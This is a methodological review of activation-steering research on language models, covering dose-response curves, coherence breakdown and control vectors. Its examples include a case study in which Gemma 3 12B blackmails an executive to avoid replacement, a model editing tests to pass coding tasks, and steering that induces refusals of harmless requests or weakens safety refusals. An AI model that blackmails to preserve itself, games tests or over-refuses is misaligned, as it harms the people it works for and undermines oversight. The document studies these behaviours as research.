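The straight lines are also limited evidence about the construct. Blas and colleagues stopped at the dose with the strongest effect, so the lines could be the middle of an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight. During the sweeps, a classifier trained on the same statements as the vector scored the answers without seeing the scenario. The scores therefore show that answers resemble those statements more as the dose rises. Blas and colleagues acknowledge that this measures style, and they used GPT-5.1 as a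 judge when they compared steering with prompting. In that comparison, the vectors outperformed a strong personality prompt in 11 of 14 models. An earlier study with a similar method had found the prompt more effective, and Blas and colleagues attribute the difference to their calibrated units and wider search. If they are right, some published findings that steering is weak may be due to a poorly chosen dose.

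A smooth curve suggests that the model treats the property as a matter of degree, with each increase in dose making the behaviour more likely. It doesn't identify the property, because any vector that favours one answer over another will produce a smooth curve, even if it represents the wrong property. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) provide a probably unintended example in *CBMAS*. They varied the dose of a "reassurance" vector in small steps from negative to positive in GPT-2 Small and plotted the difference between the model's scores for answers A and B, which equals the log-odds of A over B. With the vector added at layer 3 and the scores read at layer 6, the difference rose steadily with dose, while a random vector and a vector at right angles to the reassurance vector gave flat lines.

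However, A was the reassuring answer in every pair of texts used to build the vector, and the activations came from the final token, where the letter had just appeared. A was also the reassuring answer in the test prompts. The vector may therefore represent only "answer A", not reassurance, and neither control could detect this because neither contains the letter. Swapping the letters in half the pairs would have removed the confound, and swapping them only in the test prompts would have revealed it, because a vector for reassurance should then favour B.

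Ismail and colleagues also found that the slope depended on the layer at which they measured it. When they added the vector at the start of the model, the curve was steep at the next layer and shallow by the last. They take this to mean that later processing dilutes the signal. The slope at the last layer matters most to the researcher, because that layer's output determines what the model writes.

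### Thresholds

Sometimes behaviour stays the same over a range of doses and then changes suddenly. Several ordinary causes can produce this pattern, but it would be interesting if it reflected the construct. A model might act on some states, such as the belief that it is being tested, only once they are strong enough.

Ismail and colleagues use "tipping point" for the dose at which the model's preferred answer flips, and they locate one near zero. If the log-odds of the two answers change linearly with dose, they always cross zero at some dose, and nothing special happens to the model there. A crossing near zero dose means only that the unsteered model was close to indifferent between the two answers.

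The way the model produces its text can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, so when it chooses between two tokens, raising the probability of one from 49% to 51% takes it from never chosen to always chosen. Blas and colleagues used greedy decoding. Averaging over many scenarios smooths the result, but a researcher with a handful of prompts would see jumps. A judge that answers yes or no can also make a gradual change in tone look like a jump.

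Dose-response curves are also steeper for long tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of editing the tests at each of 50 independent steps, so it edits them in 22% of tasks. If a steering dose of 2 adds 2.4 to the log-odds at each step, the chance per step rises to about 5%, and the model edits the tests in 93% of tasks. Adding 2.4 to the log-odds for the whole task would give only 76%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, but curves for behaviours with many opportunities to occur will still tend to look more like thresholds than curves for single choices.

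To tell a real threshold from an apparent one, the researcher can measure the model's probabilities at the point of decision, instead of counting finished outcomes, and plot them as log-odds against dose. A real threshold would still appear as a flat stretch followed by a jump.

### Curves that reverse

Bas and Novak measured the most curves of this kind, covering 50 behaviours that included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, styles such as capital letters, characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The trait score typically rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily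 as the coefficient increased. For a minority of traits, mostly formatting ones, the trait score kept rising with stronger steering.

They report that characters and styles peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner as the coefficient rose. This ordering deserves little weight. The coefficients were not adjusted for vector length, so a coefficient of 5 was a larger push for a behaviour with a longer vector, which alone could make some curves fade sooner. Their table of average scores, which compares steering with prompting, also gives a different order, with personality traits at 90.8, characters at 67.1 and public figures at 51.4. They had also hoped to predict which vectors would work from the distance between the positive and negative examples, but the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045.

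In the blog comparison, whether the effect reversed at high doses depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked and then fell as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose until the text became incoherent, so the best dose was the last coherent one. After checking that repeated extractions gave much the same vector in each model, bamdad attributed the difference to architecture. The evidence for this is thin, because each model had one formality vector, each dose had three random seeds, and formality was a rough score based on vocabulary. The models also differ in their training, which may explain the difference instead. Still, a search for the best dose would miss it in some models if it stopped as soon as the effect stopped rising, and would overshoot it in others if it relied on a steady rise.

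A third model, Mistral-7B, had a flat curve for formality. When bamdad extracted the vector again from different subsets of the examples, its direction changed each time, so the flatness came from the vector and isn't evidence of how Mistral handles formality.

How to interpret a reversal depends on whether the text is still coherent at that dose. If coherence falls too, the most likely explanation is that the model can no longer express anything, including the trait. A reversal in coherent text is more informative. The behaviour may peak at a moderate dose. For example, slightly more calm could help a model notice that a task is impossible and report it, while much more could make it too indifferent to do so. Or the larger dose may induce something different instead of more of the same trait.

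### One vector, four behaviours

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed an extreme case of that last possibility. He starts from two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic made in 2024 as part of the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the strength of a feature, or the model's confidence in it, corresponds to how far the activations lie along its direction. The second is that features combine by addition, so that informal feedback would be the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality. Dose-response curves depend on the first claim, because reading them this way assumes that a larger multiple of a vector produces more of the same feature.

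Hewitt trained vectors by gradient descent to produce chosen outputs, with a penalty that discouraged other changes to the model's predictions. In one experiment he trained a single direction to steer for four tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. At each of four sizes, the vector steered for a different task and not for the other three, so no single label such as "negativity" could describe the direction.

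In the other experiment, he trained two vectors, each of which steered for a different task. Under the second claim, adding both should steer for both tasks, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. Hewitt concludes that researchers should expect a model to respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and should rely on thorough evaluation of its effects.

Hewitt anticipates and rejects the obvious objection that these vectors are unnatural. The objection is that he optimised them to behave strangely, in a space with so many dimensions that strange vectors are bound to exist, whereas a difference of means comes from what the model computes when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to call an average of activations, or a sparse autoencoder feature, more natural than a trained vector. An average in such a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object, and trained vectors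 steer better and damage the text less. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, and he allows that such a definition may exist.

There is some evidence that ordinary vectors are not very natural either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should reveal that concept's feature. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the right feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. However, the test depends on an accurate decomposition, and sparse autoencoders decompose steering vectors poorly for the reasons given earlier.

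Hewitt's answer is a strong objection to the claim that every direction has one meaning at every size. It is a weaker objection to the assumption that a calm vector built from matched texts means roughly the same thing over a modest range of doses. He accepts that some directions may be linear, but objects to relying on it. His vectors show that a model's response to a direction can change completely with size, but not how often this happens with vectors that weren't trained to produce the effect. The nearly straight lines in Blas and colleagues' sweeps suggest that such changes are uncommon between zero and the best dose, although the sweeps measured only personality traits and would have missed any new behaviour outside them.

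Hewitt's case also shows that a curve can reverse for reasons other than incoherent text. If someone plotted each of his four tasks against the size of his vector, every curve would rise and then fall, each at a different dose. In the calm experiment, the researcher should therefore repeat the manipulation check at every dose and include questions about other traits as well as calm. A vector that makes the model calmer at 2% of the activation size may have a different effect at 6%.

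## Telling a change in behaviour from a loss of coherence

As a researcher increases the strength of a steering vector, the model eventually starts to repeat itself or write gibberish. A model that writes gibberish can't edit test files, so a researcher who counts only violations would take the breakdown as evidence that a calm vector reduces rule-breaking. The researcher therefore has to find the strength at which the text breaks down, and measure coherence separately from the behaviour.

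### Why strong steering breaks a model

In training, each layer learned to process the activations that earlier layers compute from ordinary text, and those activations fill only a small part of activation space. Strong steering moves the activations outside that part, where training did not shape how later layers respond.

But moderate pushes do surprisingly little harm. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers correct errors by pulling displaced activations back towards ones that ordinary text produces. They compared natural activations with artificial ones drawn at random to match the natural average and spread. Natural activations usually grow a little longer from layer to layer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. Over later layers, the artificial activations' growth approached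 the natural rate, as it would if the model were moving them back into the natural region.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the natural region as a cluster of basins. The layers draw activations within a basin closer together and push activations in neighbouring basins apart. On this account, steering works by moving activations from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin along the refusal direction and those from compliant answers in another. Moving a single token's activations into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

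Basins should make behaviour change suddenly at a threshold, because the later layers would undo any push too small to cross the boundary. Blas and colleagues, however, found nearly straight dose-response lines. Both findings could be right if the distance to the boundary varies between prompts, since averaging many sudden switches at different steering strengths can produce a gradual curve.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) extends the log-odds model to include breakdown. It separates "preference", a model's leaning towards one of two opposite answers, from "utility", its ability to give a valid answer of either kind. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.06 to a particular favourable restaurant review and 0.02 to a matching unfavourable one. The odds of the favourable review are 3 to 1. The paper calculates utility from the combined probability, which is 0.08. If steering changes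 the two probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0005, the odds rise to 6 to 1, so preference for the favourable review increases, but the combined probability falls to 0.0035, so utility decreases.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose in a straight line at small doses, then bent and levelled off. Utility peaked near a dose of zero and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues describe the preference curve with

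log-odds of the preferred answer = (a·m + c) × D(m) + b

where m is the dose and a, b and c are constants. D(m) is close to 1 while the activations stay near the natural region, and it shrinks as they leave. When D(m) is 1, the formula is the straight line from the log-odds model.

The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most tests. But it has nine adjustable parameters, including three in D(m) for positive doses and three for negative ones, so it could fit many smooth curves. The good fit therefore doesn't show that leaving the natural region causes the decline. The utility measure would also fall if steering led the model to write a different but equally good review.

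### How large a push a model can take

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) steered models along the output directions of single neurons in the feed-forward networks and measured the relative dose at which their text collapsed. This was about 1.4 to 1.7 in Llama and Qwen models, but 0.31 in Gemma. A relative dose of 0.5 would therefore leave Llama's text coherent but cause Gemma's to collapse.

Liu attributes the difference to how concentrated the activations are. Gemma's lie close to a single direction, so a push that is small compared with their large shared component may be large compared with the rest, which carries the differences between texts.

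These figures don't apply to other kinds of vector. In bamdad's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing coherently at doses of a formality vector much above 0.197, about a seventh of Liu's collapse point for Llama models. Differences in layer and choice of tokens may explain part of the gap. Researchers therefore have to measure the collapse point for the vector, layer and tokens they use.

### Straight lines and curves

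Activations can also leave the natural region without a large push if the region is curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all the questions with the same answer to get one point for each day of the week. The seven points lay in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. A curve or surface that activations stay close to is called a manifold.

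In one experiment, researchers steered a model from one day of the week to another by replacing its activations with 50 successive points between the two days' average activations. When the points followed a curve, the model's answers moved through the days in order. When they followed a straight line, as in ordinary steering, probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other. In some of the tasks, near the middle of the line, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer of the right type.

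If the activations for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday would be three-sevenths of the way round from each other. The midpoint of the straight line between them would be only about a fifth of the way from the centre to the rim. No day lies there, so steering to that midpoint would give the later layers activations that no question about weekdays produces.

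Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's answers differed from the ones it gives without steering, and summed these differences along each path. The table gives the totals for their four tasks, with lower totals meaning more natural answers.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
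| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curve. The test was also run in reverse, by searching for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than the straight line was, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks. Results were similar for a grid of arbitrary words that the model had learned from its prompt, and for a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. In the video network, straight-line steering blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

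Every point on these straight lines lay between two natural averages, so a modest dose doesn't guarantee natural activations. If calm and agitated texts lie on a curve, half a dose of a calm vector might produce a state that no text produces, rather than a halfway calm model. Weekdays have a known order and one-word answers, but nobody knows what shape the activations form as texts go from agitated to calm. A researcher could get some idea by collecting texts of intermediate calm and checking whether their average activations fall near the line between the two extremes.

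### Angle and size

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of the activations and their length. In the earlier example, adding 3 times the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) to h = (2, 1, 0) gave (3.8, 3.4, 0). The cosine between the activations and v rose from 0.89 to 0.98, and their length rose from 2.2 to 5.1.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the angle of activations from their size in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the angle detected truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment about as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only the size did little better than chance.

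One experiment steered every token to a fixed cosine with the concept's direction and varied only the size of the activations. Damage was measured by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives each token a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5. Turning the activations to a cosine of 0.7 without changing their size sharply raised the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages. Making the turned activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and the scores for the concept moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

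Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that turning activations strongly toward a concept without changing their length shrinks the part that represents everything else. If the cosine with the concept is 0.7, the part of the activations at right angles to the concept has 0.71 of the total length, because 0.7² + 0.71² is about 1. Making the activations 20% longer raises that part to about 0.86 of the original total length. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they steered at only one layer in each model. Keeping the length fixed wasn't always harmful. When they added a plain vector and then shrank the activations back to their original length, the model behaved much as it did with the plain vector alone.

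For most psychological experiments, the change in the activations' length is a minor concern. Adding a vector at right angles to the activations at a relative dose of 0.1 turns them by about 6 degrees and lengthens them by 0.5%. At a relative dose of 1, it turns them by 45 degrees and lengthens them by 41%. Researchers who use doses near 1, or a method that rotates the activations, should report the angle and the length separately.

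### Blackmail in Gemma 3 12B

One person's case study, posted online, shows how coherence can change the meaning of a result. It covers one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, in one scenario, where the model plays an assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. The unsteered model, given the same prompt every time, blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs.

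The experimenter built a "decision" direction from the activations of runs that ended in blackmail and runs that didn't. Adding or subtracting it barely changed the behaviour. Ablating it at all 48 layers reduced the blackmail rate from 67% to 0%, but every run repeated the same few junk tokens until it reached the length limit, so the drop is not strong evidence that blackmail depends on the direction. Ablating a random direction also broke the model in three of five attempts.

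The experimenter then built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with different emotions, and added it at layer 16. Negative doses push towards calm.

| Condition | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, −2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, −1 | 13% | 100% |
| No steering | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, +1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, +2 | 0% | 7% |
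| Four random vectors, size 2 | 0% | 0% |
| "Decision" direction ablated | 0% | 0% |

Four conditions in the table have a blackmail rate of 0%, but only the result for calm at −2 is evidence about blackmail. Without the coherence column, a reader might conclude that strong desperation prevents blackmail, or that calm does no more than a random vector.

The post reports 15 to 20 runs per condition, and 15 is the only number in that range that fits all the percentages. If there were 15, blackmail fell from 10 runs to 2 under calm at −1. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if steering had no effect, gives p ≈ 0.008, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. Under desperation at +1, blackmail rose from 10 runs to 12, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.68). The description of the direction as a two-way dial therefore rests mostly on the evidence that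 calm lowers blackmail, because the evidence that desperation raises it is much weaker.

The experiment also lacks a random vector at size 1. The result at −1 is the cleanest in the table because every output was coherent, but a random vector of the same size might also have lowered blackmail while leaving the text readable, for example by making the model worse at planning. The random vectors at size 2 can't test this, because they made the text unreadable and so left no meaningful blackmail rate to compare. They do show that the calm vector damages the text much less than a random vector of the same size. The experimenter estimated about an 80% chance that the steering effect is real and about a 50% chance that emotion explains it.

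Random vectors sometimes do less damage than vectors built to change a behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabrication at layers 19 to 32 and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. At a dose of −1.5, two of the vectors built from the tokens of the model's responses raised perplexity to 276 and 401, while vectors built from the last token of the prompt raised it to about 14. Random vectors left perplexity near its unsteered level. The vectors from responses also steered less effectively, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that finished answers are usually a worse source of steering vectors.

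### Fixing the usable range

To find the usable range, the researcher can run the whole sweep on prompts that won't appear in the main experiment and score only coherence. The prompts should resemble the real task in length and format. A vector that leaves a two-sentence reply coherent may make a long programming session incoherent, because the steering continues at every token and the model's degraded output becomes part of its input.

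The judge that scores traits can also score coherence. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards 36 writing styles. For each style, they chose the dose with the strongest effect that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. Earlier work had generally used a threshold of 50. They found that many styles couldn't be steered reliably without making the text incoherent.

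An average coherence score of 75 is still a loose standard for a psychological experiment, because it could come from three perfect outputs and one scored at zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the model broke the rule should instead require a minimum share of coherent outputs, such as 95%. Picking the dose with the strongest effect under a coherence limit also exaggerates the effect, as picking the best of many layers does, so the researcher should fix the range of doses in advance and report the results for every dose in it.

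Limiting the dose to preserve coherence usually sacrifices little of the steering effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a dose sweep in Gemma 2 2B for vectors that reduced toxicity or induced fear or sadness. The effects levelled off as the dose rose, while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply beyond the chosen dose.

Perplexity takes little compute and can supplement the judge. The scoring model has to run without the vector, because a steered model may assign high probability to its own strange text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) scored text this way and found that average perplexity rose only from 2.27 to 2.48 under ordinary steering, while a fluency rating fell from 4.16 to 3.98. Very low perplexity is also a warning sign, since a sentence repeated forty times is easy to predict. *CircuitSteer* (2026) therefore accepts only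 doses at which normalised perplexity lies between 0.01 and 1.5, treating values near zero as a sign of repetitive or collapsed text and values above 1.5 as a sign of incoherence. A rise in perplexity can be harmless, though, because angry or archaic prose is less predictable than a model's usual style.

Once the range is fixed, the paper should plot behaviour and coherence against the same doses and continue both curves past the range, so readers can see where the text becomes incoherent. Someone should also read a sample of outputs at every dose. In the Gemma case study, reading the ablated outputs exposed the false result.

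A researcher comparing two vectors, such as calm and politeness, can match them on coherence instead of dose. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the dose at which each method reaches a chosen average coherence, then compares the traits at those doses. This is a fair way for an engineer to judge which method works better for the same loss of coherence, but matching two vectors on coherence doesn't mean that they changed their constructs by equal amounts.

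### Why dropping incoherent outputs causes bias

If researchers steer strongly and discard the gibberish, the rate of rule-breaking among the remaining outputs can be misleading, because steering determines which outputs remain, and those may differ from the discarded ones.

Suppose the calm experiment has 100 hard tasks, in which the unsteered model breaks the rule half the time, and 100 easy ones, in which it breaks the rule 10% of the time. The overall rate is 30%. A strong vector has no effect on rule-breaking but turns the output into gibberish in 80 of the hard tasks and 20 of the easy ones. The coherent outputs then come from 20 hard tasks with 10 violations and 80 easy tasks with 8, so the rate among them is 18%. Calm appears to have cut rule-breaking by 12 points, although it had no effect on it. Counting the gibberish as obedience makes the error larger, because the rate becomes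 18 violations in 200 tasks, or 9%.

Comparing the same tasks with and without steering removes the bias in this example. On the 100 tasks where the steered text stayed coherent, the unsteered model also breaks the rule 18% of the time. This works only if the task determines whether the text becomes incoherent. If the model is more likely to become incoherent in runs where it has begun to plan a violation, the remaining runs will still contain unusually few violations.

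A safer approach is to calculate the rate twice, assuming first that none of the incoherent outputs would have shown the behaviour and then that all of them would have. In the Gemma case study, 11 of the 15 outputs at calm −2 were coherent and none contained blackmail. If all four incoherent runs would otherwise have ended in blackmail, the rate would be 27% instead of 0%. Compared with 10 of 15 unsteered runs, that gives p ≈ 0.07, so the result is still suggestive but no longer clear under the worst assumption. The two rates differ by the share of incoherent outputs, which is another reason to use steering strengths that keep nearly all outputs coherent. At 95% coherence, they differ by 5 points.

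### Damage in fluent text

Steering can make a model worse at a task while its text stays fluent, so a researcher who checks only fluency can miss the decline. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form rather than by the believability of their conclusions. Fluency, measured by perplexity, held up at the most effective steering strengths and fell significantly only at higher ones. Steering sharply reduced performance on tests of factual knowledge, while performance on formal logic often held up better.

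Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, propose a mechanism for such losses. The model compares a "query" for the current token with a "key" for each token so far to set how much attention each one gets. On their test tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of the attention. Adding steering vectors to the queries shifted attention away from those few tokens, more so at higher doses. Removing only the parts of the vectors that caused this shift cut the loss of performance on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

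Luo and colleagues steered only the queries. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, the keys and much else, so the same effect probably occurs there but is harder to isolate. In the calm experiment, the few tokens that matter would include the sentence forbidding the model to edit the tests. A vector could make the model break that rule by drawing attention away from the sentence, and the model's code and comments might still read well.

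A judge who looks at one paragraph at a time can also miss repetition, so it needs its own measure, such as the share of an output's word pairs that are distinct. *VISPA* (2026) measures repetition, gibberish and response length separately. Of its three steering methods, the one that produced the least gibberish did not produce the least repetition, and a single score would have hidden this difference.

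The best way to check whether steering has impaired a model's reasoning is to use a version of the task without the temptation to cheat. The researcher can give the model programming tasks of the same length that have an honest solution, steer it at the same strengths, and count how many tasks it solves. If a calm vector lowers both rule-breaking and the number of solved tasks, the model may have stopped editing the tests because it could no longer work out how.

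## Controls and the measurement of off-target effects

A calm vector can reduce rule-breaking for reasons other than calm, even when the steered model still writes fluently and solves its programming tasks. To test these explanations, the researcher runs the same tasks under control conditions. The researcher adds control vectors at the same layer, on the same tokens and at the same dose as the calm vector. The table lists the controls in the order it makes sense to add them.

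| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model rarely breaks the rule in these tasks anyway |
| Random vectors of the same size | Any push of this size disturbs the model |
| Vectors for unrelated concepts | Any push along a direction the model uses has this effect |
| The calm vector with its sign reversed | The effect depends on how far the activations move, whichever way they go |
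| A vector for the nearest rival, politeness | The calm vector works through the politeness it carries |
| A prompt that asks for calm | The effect occurs only with activations that no text would produce |

The unsteered condition should run through the same code as the other conditions, with the vector multiplied by zero. If its outputs differ from the untouched model's when both always choose the most probable token, the code itself is changing the model.

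### Random vectors

To make a random vector, the researcher draws each of its numbers from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the calm vector. One random vector is not enough, because some affect behaviour more than others. Suppose the researcher draws 19 random vectors, and the calm vector lowers rule-breaking more than any of them does. If the calm vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, so p = 0.05. Reaching p = 0.01 this way takes 99 random vectors.

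Random vectors are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any direction chosen beforehand, so it barely moves the activations along the directions that later layers respond to. A calm vector comes from real differences between texts and probably lies partly along several of those directions, so it could have a larger effect than every random vector even if it doesn't represent calm.

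Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a stricter control. They take the texts that would supply a difference of means, assign them to two groups at random and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting vector reflects ways real texts differ, but not the concept. In the calm experiment, each group should contain equal numbers of calm and agitated texts. Otherwise one group may by chance contain more calm texts, and scaling the small difference up to the size of the steering vector would put a good deal of calm into the control.

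Researchers disagree about whether random vectors have any effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the study of 67 behaviours mentioned earlier, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found almost none. A judge model scored most behaviours from 1 to 4, and random vectors at 7.5 times the usual dose moved the scores by about 0.007. But Korznikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, report that steering in random directions can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

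Both findings may be right. Ong and colleagues checked only six cases with one random seed, and an average can hide rare changes. If one answer in 400 went from the bottom of the scale to the top, the average would rise by only 0.0075. The effect of random vectors also depends on the dose. In the Gemma blackmail study, random vectors of size 2 left no coherent output. A researcher therefore has to measure how random vectors affect the behaviour under study, using the same model and dose as the experiment.

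### Vectors that carry other concepts

Vectors for unrelated concepts are a harder test than random vectors, because they push along directions that the model does use. For the calm experiment, the researcher might build vectors for formal writing, interest in sport and the past tense, using the same method and number of texts as for the calm vector. Each should pass its own manipulation check, since a vector that doesn't change how strongly the output expresses its concept is little better than a random one. The researcher should also choose the concepts before seeing the results. Otherwise, if a concept's vector lowers rule-breaking, the researcher may be tempted to decide that the concept is related to calm.

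Reversing a vector's sign can show that an effect depends on the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues found that some vectors, added weakly to Gemma 2 2B, slightly improved its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reversing these vectors eliminated the gains or turned them into losses, so weak disturbance in general did not cause the gains. But the reversal applies to everything the vector represents. If the calm vector also contains politeness, subtracting it makes the model both less calm and less polite, and either change could explain a rise in rule-breaking.

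To separate calm from politeness, the researcher can measure how each vector changes calm, politeness and rule-breaking. Suppose these are the results, with calm and politeness in points on a judge's scale and rule-breaking in percentage points.

| Vector | Change in calm | Change in politeness | Change in rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | +20 | +12 | −15 |
| Politeness | +3 | +20 | −4 |

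If politeness were the only cause and its effect were proportional, the 12-point rise in politeness from the calm vector would lower rule-breaking by 12/20 × 4 = 2.4 points. The vector lowered rule-breaking by 15 points, so most of the effect needs another explanation. This calculation assumes that the judge can tell calm from politeness and that the two don't interact. A researcher can test for an interaction by adding both vectors together.

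### How many behaviours one vector changes

Ong and colleagues measured how steering for one behaviour changes others in two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours they studied include empathy, humour, asking clarifying questions, giving minimal answers, checking code for security and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer.

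1. For each vector, they found the widest range of doses at which every sampled output passed checks for perplexity and repetition.
2. They steered at five evenly spaced doses in that range, on 96 prompts, and drew four outputs per prompt at each dose. The prompts came in six kinds, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and messages from upset customers, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear. With 67 vectors, this gives 67 × 96 × 5 × 4, or about 128,000 outputs per model.
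3. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored every output on all 67 behaviours.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the score against the dose. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the average by the width of the dose range.

The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is therefore

(width of the dose range for i) × (average slope of the score for j against the dose of i)

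Suppose the doses run from −0.02 to 0.02, and the initiative score falls in equal steps from 2.6 to 1.8. The slope is −20 points per unit of dose and the dose range is 0.04 wide, so the effect is −0.8 points. The cross-effect matrix is a table of all these effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

An effect counted as real if the 96 slopes differed reliably from zero, after a correction meant to keep false positives below 5% of the effects counted. Only vectors that passed their manipulation check counted as steered behaviours.

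Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a real side effect, or 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the smaller Gemma model 7% of them exceeded half a point, compared with 22% to 23% in the other two models. But the largest were about as large as the effect a researcher would hope to see in the target behaviour. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. Some vectors also had far fewer side effects than others. In the same model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

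One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix, so many rows were roughly multiples of a single row. That pattern contrasted elaboration with terseness. When initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching rose, punchiness and minimal answers fell, and vice versa. The matrix had the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 after Ong and colleagues shuffled its entries.

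The judge could have created this pattern by giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours at once. Ong and colleagues had the same judge score unsteered text on the same scales, and the strongest pattern there explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Changes in length explained at most 19% of the variance in the steering effects, and the pattern remained after they adjusted the scores for length. The pattern therefore seems to come from steering.

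Brevity is a serious rival explanation in the calm experiment. A calm vector might make the model terser, and a terse model does less unprompted. It may stop once its program fails, whereas a more active model would look for the test file. The researcher should therefore include a brevity vector among the controls and record the length of each answer and the number of steps the model takes. Checking for brevity alone isn't enough, though, because between 43% and 50% of the individual side effects were due more to something other than the main pattern.

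The matrix depends heavily on its judge. A second judge from another model family gave very similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the outputs both scored. One of the researchers also rated outputs for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, correcting drafts that a language model had written, but the rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The counts of side effects are therefore more reliable as evidence that steering affects many behaviours than as measurements of any particular one.

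### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals persisted when Ong and colleagues checked each half of the prompts separately.

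The log-odds model shows how this can happen. A vector v changes a behaviour by w · v, where w contains that behaviour's readout weights. Steering A therefore changes B by w_B · v_A, while steering B changes A by w_A · v_B, and these need not be equal. For example, if v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), w_A = (1, −1) and w_B = (0.5, 1), then steering A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5, while steering B raises B by 1.1 and lowers A by 0.2.

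Many researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity. In this example it is 0.6 whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict two effects with opposite signs. Across the three models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects that Ong and colleagues held out, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. A low cosine similarity between a calm vector and a politeness vector is therefore poor evidence that steering one trait won't change the other.

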